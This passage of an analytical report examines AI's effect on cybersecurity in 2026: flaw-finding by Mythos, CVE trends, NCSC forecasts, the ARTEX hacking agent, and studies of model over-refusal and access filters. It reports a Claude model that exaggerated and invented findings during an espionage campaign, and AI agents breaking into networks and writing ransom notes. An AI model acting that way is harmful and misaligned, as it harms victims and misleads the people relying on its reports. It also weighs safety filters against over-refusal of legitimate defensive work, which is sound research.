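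The models found thousands of real flaws, and Anthropic is right that people are now the bottleneck. But Anthropic chose how many reports to send to maintainers who were already overloaded, and the public record shows no repair yet for most of those reports.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

None of this shows whether Mythos finds flaws better than earlier models or was simply used more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence up to June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

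Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several of the tests were too easy to separate them.

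Much of the evidence for the jump comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so those three could conceivably favor its models. The fourth is the British AISI's simulated networks, where Mythos Preview also did much better than earlier models. The jump is therefore probably real, though its size is less certain.

No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to compare the best models, since scores on CyberGym were already close to the maximum. Epoch AI instead counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the launch of Mythos Preview, but also with a big rise in spending, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. An earlier model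 with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think so. The first is AISLE's claim that even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and AISLE has a competing system. The second is that Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl after other AI tools had searched the code. Epoch AI suggests that those tools had already found everything Mythos could have found. Unless the six flaws confirmed in November were in new code, they make this less convincing, since there was apparently more to find.

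The closest comparison of two models on one program comes from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic doesn't say how much computing or staff time went into each search. A proper test would give both models the same code and budget, then count the distinct flaws developers confirm.

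Epoch AI concludes that any advantage Claude has in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which would save time for the people who check the reports. Later evidence gives this only limited support. The outside firms confirmed most of the findings they reviewed, but the severity ratings were far too high, and many of the reports to curl were not vulnerabilities. Claude may still be better at these things than earlier models, since the ledger has no comparable figures for them.

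Schneier was more dismissive, writing in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence supports doubting that Mythos is better, but not flatly denying it. Schneier also complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Each ledger entry does contain a digital fingerprint of the finding, which will let outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered it, but they can't judge whether the flaw is real until the details come out.

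### What the 2026 totals count

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. These are published records of flaws, whether or not anyone has fixed or attacked them. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks such counts, they have grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers.

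The number of new flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic accounts for only about 0.5% of the year's records, so others must have done most of this searching.

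Other figures count repairs. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large developers with paid staff and well-supported open-source projects can evidently repair flaws in bulk, but neither figure measures how many customers have installed the repairs.

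VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% and says it has been stable. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, in this case from about 670 to 1,400. Zero Day Clock chooses not to calculate this share, because a change in who may issue CVE numbers affects the total but not the attacks. A flaw used against one company also counts the same in this share as one used against thousands.

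Attackers have used two of Anthropic's 442 flaws, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. At a rate of 1.4%, about six would be expected, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Many of the flaws are also recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. Glasswing aims to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them, so the number should also be low if it works.

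### From a repair to a lower risk

Google divides the work on a flaw in its Chrome browser into five steps: finding it, assessing it, fixing it, releasing an update and having the user restart the browser. The user isn't protected until the restart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws for which the victim hasn't installed an available patch.

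A patch can also fail to remove the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws under varied conditions. To succeed, a patch had to close every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. Six difficult flaws are too few to estimate how often ordinary patches fail, but the number of patches models write should not be treated as the number of flaws removed.

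Even a good patch that everyone installs reduces risk only if attackers would otherwise have found and used the flaw it fixes. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that current models can find, and a defender and an attacker each find 10 at random. On average, they have one in common, so repairing the defender's 10 leaves the attacker with nine. If the program has just 12 such flaws, they have about eight in common, and the repairs leave the attacker with about two.

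Anthropic has observed that different searchers increasingly find the same flaws, so attackers are more likely to know about a flaw that someone else has reported. This makes installing repairs quickly more useful and puts projects with a long queue of unrepaired reports at greater risk. No public count measures this overlap well. Maintainers could help by recording how many people independently reported each flaw. Meanwhile, security teams could give priority to flaws under attack and to systems that outsiders can reach, as Abdullahi (2026) recommends in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

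## Reports of misuse and official threat forecasts

Most of the public evidence on how attackers use models comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask a model to do, and governments, which hear about some of the break-ins that follow. Both choose which cases to describe and rarely release the underlying records.

### Developers' threat reports

Early reports described fairly minor help to attackers. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for translation, background research, fixing code and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI judged that the models gave them little that ordinary tools didn't. In January 2025, Google similarly found that state-backed groups using its Gemini models were working faster but doing nothing new.

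Anthropic's cases from later in 2025 were more serious. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills directed an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month. The agent got into company networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In other cases, North Korean operatives who could barely program used models to keep engineering jobs at large American companies, and people with no expertise in cryptography sold ransomware to other criminals.

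The figure of 17 counts the organisations that one offender attacked, so it doesn't show how common such offenders are.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, such as government agencies and technology companies, and had got into a small number of them. The company said the model had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

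Some security researchers doubted the report because it contained none of the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore had only Anthropic's word for who was responsible and how much the model had done. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If an agent sends 900 requests to a network and a person makes 100 decisions about where to look next, the agent has done 90% of the work by one count, but the attack might have failed without the person.

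Jackson and colleagues accept Anthropic's account and call the change between the two campaigns a critical turning point. That was a strong conclusion to draw from one company's description of its own cases. Government reports from late 2026 make it much more believable that attackers run largely automated campaigns, though they don't confirm the details of this one.

Google later also reported misuse that did more than speed up attackers' work. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* credits the company with disrupting the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet.

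### What "highly likely" means

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes forecasts as well as cases. Its analysts use the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's probability yardstick, a fixed list of terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. The examples in the table come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

| Term | Probability | Example from the forecast to 2027 |
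|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if protection lags or stays the same |
| Likely | 55–75% | Capable open models make it easier to build similar models and tools |
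| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals use AI more |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient |

"Unlikely" here means a chance of roughly three in ten, which is much higher than the word suggests in ordinary speech. A company that assumed fully automated attacks would not happen before 2028 was ignoring that chance.

A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was good. If the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called 20 separate events highly likely, 16 to 18 of them should happen, and a record of all 20 would show whether its analysts were too cautious or too alarmed. Many of its forecasts are worded too loosely to score this way. In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Checking this would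 require a reliable count of attacks and an estimate of how many would have happened without AI.

### From the 2025 forecast to the 2026 assessment

The forecast about fully automated attacks became outdated fastest. In 2025, the NCSC expected skilled attackers to stay involved until at least 2027, with AI automating parts of their work. By July 2026, the NCSC was warning that attackers would soon be able to launch fully autonomous attacks covering every stage of an intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

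The original forecast may still prove correct, depending on what "advanced" and "fully automated" mean. OpenAI's Astra models took over the simulated Zero Energy network without human help, but real attackers still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The forecast's claim about skill has held up less well, because the FBI now says that people with minimal technical expertise can run complex attacks on many targets at once.

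Other governments had already shortened their timelines. On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a rare joint statement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agencies warned that advanced models would probably increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months, and that leaders should not leave the matter to technical staff. The agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

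The alert's use of "transform" is too vague to check, although its timeframe of "months" is precise enough. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. These observations didn't refute the alert, which also covered defence, but they were of little help to organisations deciding how much to spend.

In November 2026, the NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and in its annual review. Two of the main judgements, reported in Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026), are that by 2028 attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI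 on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale.

The infrastructure forecast is narrower than some of the coverage implied. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) mentions ransomware in the article but not in the headline. An attack on a single water company would fulfil the forecast, even if the company restored its systems within a day. The NCSC did not make the far more alarming forecast that AI would cause a long blackout.

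Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed old weaknesses more than new methods of attack. He said organisations had tolerated flaws for too long, and attackers could now find and use them on a once unimaginable scale. In June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had rated it only likely that attackers would be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

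According to the review, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. It gave support in 337 cases (18%) and rated 80 as nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar methods, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of real accounts.

Intrusions that used familiar methods could still have involved AI, because these categories record how an intruder got in. An AI agent that breaks in through an old flaw is counted the same way as a person who does. The figures also stop at the end of August, just before the NCSC began to see a clear change.

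### The attacks of autumn 2026

Much of the change involved ARTEX, an open-source program that turns an ordinary language model into a hacking agent. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it in October, saying that others had abused it. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and states were still using copies of it (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

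Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the text of the alert and includes two cases. In one, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The other affected customers of ConnectWise's backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations. The second figure counts attempts, so it is a weaker measure of harm.

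The alert mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages that were visible on the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 between June and late November, which is probably higher partly because it covers almost six months. Neither figure is a count of attackers, because researchers and companies testing their own defences run some of the copies. But 90% of the pages in the larger count first appeared after the developer withdrew the program, so withdrawing it clearly didn't stop people from using it.

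On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the warning to similar tools and described a general shift towards largely automated attacks. "Super Intelligence" is the notice's term for AI and doesn't mean that attackers have a system cleverer than any human, since ARTEX can run on ordinary commercial models. ThreatRoundup points out that the notice doesn't name any victims or give the number of incidents.

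The best-known target was the European Commission, which detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, but its investigation was still open.

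A Commission spokesperson called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, citing findings by CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press story, says this was the first time the EU had reported an attack with an AI tool. It may not have been the first such attack, since the Commission confirmed this one only after journalists had written about it, four weeks after the first signs.

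The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so its response, rather than the attackers, may have caused some of the ten days of disruption. The public account doesn't separate the two causes.

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agent-based hacking tools, which attackers combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

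The NCSC said the tools offered no new capability but also called them "an uplift in capability". These descriptions can both be true because an agent can make a known attack practical on a larger scale. A human attacker could find a forgotten password on a clinic's website but would rarely spend days looking for it. An agent checks everything, learns from each failure and costs little to run, so it can search thousands of clinics' websites this way. The tools also generated a lot of noise, so they were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might not be.

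Three weeks earlier, as Martin reported, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if victims reported the autumn's incidents late. The number of cases would help settle this, because a marked rise from five cases means something very different from one from 500.

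The NCSC based its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on laboratory evidence. It published the warning on 1 December, after the Astra models solved Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. The autumn's attackers mostly had weaker models than Astra. If AISI's estimate of the lag between open-weight and leading models holds, attackers could download models comparable to Astra by about mid-2027.

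### Does AI favour attackers?

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. An attack has a clear sign of success, such as a working exploit, and automated systems are good at pursuing a goal they can check. Defensive work often has no such sign, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

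Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive action affects a system that people are using, and a bad firewall rule can shut down a business as thoroughly as an intruder could. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

Attackers can use a much less reliable model than defenders can. If an attacker's agent makes 100 attempts a day and 1% of them work, the attacker breaks in every day. But if a defender's agent makes 100 changes a day and 1% of them break something, the company has an outage every day and will switch the agent off.

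Chismon limits the argument by recommending that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. His blog post also includes a framework for deciding what to automate, based on how far an action reaches, how severe its effects could be, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether someone can reverse it. On most of these criteria, blocking one suspicious email is a much better candidate for automation than changing the settings of a hospital's whole network.

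Six weeks later, Chismon's employer, the NCSC, published an annual review that differs less from his position than it seems to. The review says the structural advantage will stay with defenders because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. But it adds that defenders will need investment and clear direction to realise this advantage. It describes what defenders could achieve, while Chismon describes what they can safely do now.

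The best reply to Chismon is that some defensive work has a clear sign of success and doesn't touch live systems. Developers can search a copy of a program for flaws, confirm each one by running the copy, and test the repair before release. In a government pilot called Project DROMOS, AI searched live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, also lists strengthening systems among the main uses of AI for defenders.

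This reply works better for finding flaws than for repairing them. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, many repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. A defender who installs such repairs without review runs the risk that Chismon describes.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, responds to such warnings by recalling similar fears in the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools became widely available. Attackers used them, but serious defenders also added them to their own testing, and hacking did not become effortless for everyone. The commentary argues that the danger is greatest before defenders adapt. Nearly all of this is compatible with Chismon's warning, which is mainly about the short term.

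The comparison with the 2000s is weak in one respect, because the older tools still needed someone who knew what to do with the results, while an agent can decide on the next step itself. Computer Weekly reports that Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, worries most about powerful capabilities becoming accessible to new attackers. A large bank may adapt within months, but a clinic with no security staff may take years and could be worse off even if defenders as a whole benefit.

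The 2025 forecast described this split as almost certain, with some systems keeping up with AI-enabled threats and a large number falling behind.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Jackson and colleagues compare the thresholds AI companies use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, and find them poorly connected to evidence. Most describe an ability in words that leave a lot of room for judgement, such as "meaningful uplift" in Microsoft's thresholds and harm at "severe scale" in Google's.

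One of the thresholds set by Magic, an AI start-up, is more quantitative. A model reaches it by cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. A tester could in principle measure this, but would first need to know what the work costs without the model.

Meta starts with outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully updated corporate network, and then names the ability that would make each one possible. For the network takeover, that ability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. Success on these challenges is a doubtful proxy for the ability to take over a network, since GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on short attack tasks but never solved Zero Energy.

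Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to connect test results with harm. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events joined by arrows, where each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. Some of the probabilities can come from test scores, and the rest from incident data or expert opinion. Their case study applies the method to phishing.

Suppose 30% of the organisations an attacker targets have a team watching the network. An agent breaks into 5% of those and 40% of the others, so its overall success rate is 29.5% (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40%). A test on a range without a security team can help to estimate the 40%, but the 30% and 5% have to come from other sources. If 60% of organisations had such a team, the success rate would fall to 19%, even if the model stayed the same.

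Estimating harm also requires knowing the number of attempts and the average loss per success. With 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 29.5% and an average loss of £50,000 per success, losses total about £15 million. If cheaper attacks persuade criminals to make 5,000 attempts, losses rise to about £74 million. No benchmark measures how many people will attack, or whether the extra attempts will hit richer or poorer victims.

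The average loss is uncertain as well, because a few attacks cost far more than the rest. Constantin cites government research that estimates the yearly cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, equal to more than 1% of that total. An estimate based on a sample of ordinary incidents could easily leave out the most costly attacks.

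These uncertainties multiply, so if the success rate, the number of attempts and the average loss could each be twice or half the best guess, the estimate of harm could be too low or too high by a factor of eight. A company that set its threshold at £50 million of extra harm could then honestly judge the same model to be above or below that threshold.

Stating the guesses as numbers is still better than leaving them implicit in a phrase like "meaningful uplift", because critics can see which number they disagree with and analysts can revise it when new evidence appears. For example, the autumn's attacks should change estimates of how many people are willing to use such tools, even if they don't change estimates of what the best models can do.

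### What case reports miss

A developer can investigate only the use of its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, and someone who buys access from an illegal reseller may appear only as part of the reseller's traffic. The NCSC named both as reasons the autumn's attacks were so cheap, so developers' reports probably miss a growing share of misuse. A drop in reported cases could mean attackers have moved elsewhere.

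Investigators who see only the victim's side have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI, since a stolen password looks the same whether a person or an AI guessed it. NCC Group, a security company that responds to many incidents, expects AI use to make attackers faster and more competent, and says this change may be hard to spot at first. Careless attackers using a well-known tool are easier to recognise than careful ones using their own. The known cases are therefore likely to make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are, and the finding that such attacks are noisy may partly reflect which ones people noticed.

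The number of reported cases also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for them. If a company finds 10 cases of misuse one year and 30 the next, misuse may have tripled, or the company may have hired more investigators. A useful report would include how many accounts the company checked and how it checked them, so that readers could tell which explanation is more likely.

Even a well-documented case doesn't show what would have happened without the model. The criminal who attacked 17 organisations might have attacked fewer or none, or might have hired a more skilled partner and attacked just as many. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps, but only on exercises, because researchers cannot repeat a real crime without the model.

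The people who report cases also have their own interests. When an AI company describes a dangerous campaign it stopped, it advertises the power of its model and the quality of its monitoring. It also admits that its safeguards failed for a while, so it has a reason to keep other cases quiet. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and government agencies need budgets. The annual review that warned of more attacks also announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million for a centre to find flaws in Britain's infrastructure.

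Victims may prefer to say nothing, or to blame an advanced AI attack when the cause was an unpatched server. The NCSC had less to gain from saying that attackers used old methods and that basic precautions would have stopped nearly all of them, so that part of its evidence is easier to believe.

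## Tests of refusals and restricted access

The supplier of a clinic's booking program might ask a model to look for flaws in the code, and an intruder with a stolen copy might make the same request word for word. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of a request that could come from either a defender or an attacker. A safeguard based only on the text of the request must allow both requests or block both.

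Many safety tests count only how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They don't measure over-refusal, the term researchers use for refusing legitimate requests.

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal with 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, all released in 2024, answered each request once. A program searched the replies for typical phrases such as "I'm unable to" and counted flat refusals, polite deflections and deliberately vague answers all as refusals.

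| Requests | Share refused (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2 |
| With an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5 |
| Without such a word | 11.2 |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) | 21.8 |
| Without such a sign | 11.6 |
| With an attack-related word and a sign of authorisation | 50.0 |
| With an attack-related word only | 28.7 |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were most common for hardening systems (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%), and there were none for log analysis.

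Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack-related words as equivalent in meaning, but students wrote them for different purposes. Students who wrote "exploit" may also have asked for riskier things. One student, who wanted to train teammates, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. A person who knew nothing else about the student might have refused that request too.

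Individual words also explain little about which requests the models refuse. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning. Given one refused and one answered request, it picked out the refused one 83% of the time. A program that used only attack-related words and authorisation was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a whole request resembles a harmful one.

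The finding about authorisation is the most surprising, but it rests on few cases. The published percentages imply that about 130 requests contained a sign of authorisation and only about ten of these also contained an attack-related word, so the 50% refusal rate represents about five refusals. Campbell and colleagues also rewrote requests to remove the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They say they rewrote refused requests. If they rewrote only those, the rate could hardly have risen, and some requests might have got an answer on a second try without any change.

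Stating that the work was authorised evidently did little to reduce refusals, even if it doesn't increase them. This is partly reasonable, because anyone can claim to have permission.

The program that counted refusals made many mistakes. Its list of refusal phrases includes "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain. These mistakes are probably most common in malware analysis and in replies about exploits, where the study found high refusal rates.

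Three members of the team checked 200 replies by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, compared with 50% for the program, and concluded that the published rates are upper bounds. But the program had flagged only 12% of all replies as refusals, so the 200 can't have been typical. If 100 of them were flagged and 100 unflagged, the reported 80% agreement means that 35 of the flagged replies were not refusals and 5 of the unflagged ones were. At those rates, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out across the whole study, leaving the overall refusal rate at about 12%. The comparisons between tasks and wordings are less certain, because the errors may not be spread evenly.

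The sample contains no attackers, so it can't show how many harmful requests the same models would have refused. A model with no safeguards would have scored best. Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so the study doesn't show that refusals lowered any team's score. They warn that refusals would do more harm to automated agents, which may not be able to rephrase a request. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

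### Harmful and legitimate requests in developers' tests

Developers can test for both errors, complying with malicious requests and refusing permitted ones, because they write the requests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports such a test. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. Models working as coding agents received 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. The test ran without separate filters, so it measured the models' own behaviour.

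| Model | Malicious requests not refused (%) | Permitted requests not completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 23.4 | 2.7 |

Compared with Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 failed on far fewer permitted requests but complied with about twice as many malicious ones. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more often. The two errors don't always trade off, though. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many malicious requests as Mythos Preview and completed more of the permitted ones.

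Anthropic ran each request ten times, which makes the scores steadier but doesn't add new situations. The malicious and permitted requests also asked for different things, so a model could often tell them apart from the text. The test doesn't cover the harder case in which a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing.

The same document reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests when customers' software called it directly. This figure could easily mislead a security team, because the test covered 16 sensitive subjects, not just security, and counted whether the customer got an answer. An answer from a weaker model would presumably count too, and a weaker model answers many of the security requests sent to Fable 5.

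### A head start for selected organisations

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners in April 2026 to give defenders of critical software time to find and repair flaws before similar models reached the public or attackers. This head start only helps if the flaws are repaired, and no repair is publicly known for most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

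Limiting access to a selected list also leaves out most defenders. A clinic can benefit when a large supplier fixes its software, but it can't use the model to check a program written by a small local firm. In August, Anthropic responded by offering Mythos 5 inside security products. Customers receive a result, such as a suggested patch, but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues that this is much safer than direct access. It also announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

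This is a good answer for organisations that already buy such products. But Anthropic's own scanner requires an Enterprise plan, and an independent researcher may need to question the model directly to follow up an unexpected result. Anthropic said in June that it would "soon" let security organisations apply for access to Mythos 5 through a broader programme. At the start of September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version still described this as planned for the near future.

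### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version, came out on 9 June. A monitor screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most services, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argues that this is much better than a refusal, and that it lets the public use the model's other abilities without waiting for perfect filters.

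The Anthropic tests suggest that substituting Opus 4.8 for Mythos 5 hinders attackers more than defenders. Without filters, Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80.0% of the programs in one search for unknown flaws, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. When the task was to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A defender who gets the weaker model loses some ability to find flaws, while an attacker loses most of the ability to exploit them, at least in Firefox. CyberScoop describes the security abilities users still have with Opus 4.8 as impressive, though not unique.

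Security staff immediately complained that the filter blocked harmless work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code triggered it. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic's Penn acknowledged that the filter might block some harmless requests at first and said the company was working on it.

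Anthropic said early on that the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. This is consistent with the complaints, because most people don't use Fable 5 for security. If 4% of sessions were about security and the filters interrupted all of them, the overall figure would still be below 5%.

Some of the blocking was deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic also published a list of what the filter should block and allow. It should block penetration testing, even though this is normal professional work, until the company has better ways to identify trustworthy users. It should allow secure coding, log analysis and the study of malware. By Anthropic's own standard, Suiche's example was a mistake,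 but blocking a penetration tester is intended policy.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a report that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a filter that interrupted harmless coding more often than before. Even customers who had never set off a filter had no access for almost three weeks, which is a good reason for a security team not to depend on one model.

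Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupts less defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch. Users can have it search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that people without the source code are more likely to be attackers. This is a sensible rough guide, but it fails for open-source software, whose code attackers can also read. The restriction also prevents a clinic from using the model to check a program it has bought.

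### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests a day, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. The company can choose between two filters:

| Filter | Attackers' requests blocked | Defenders' requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 70 (70%) | 198 (2%) |
| Stricter | 95 (95%) | 1,485 (15%) |

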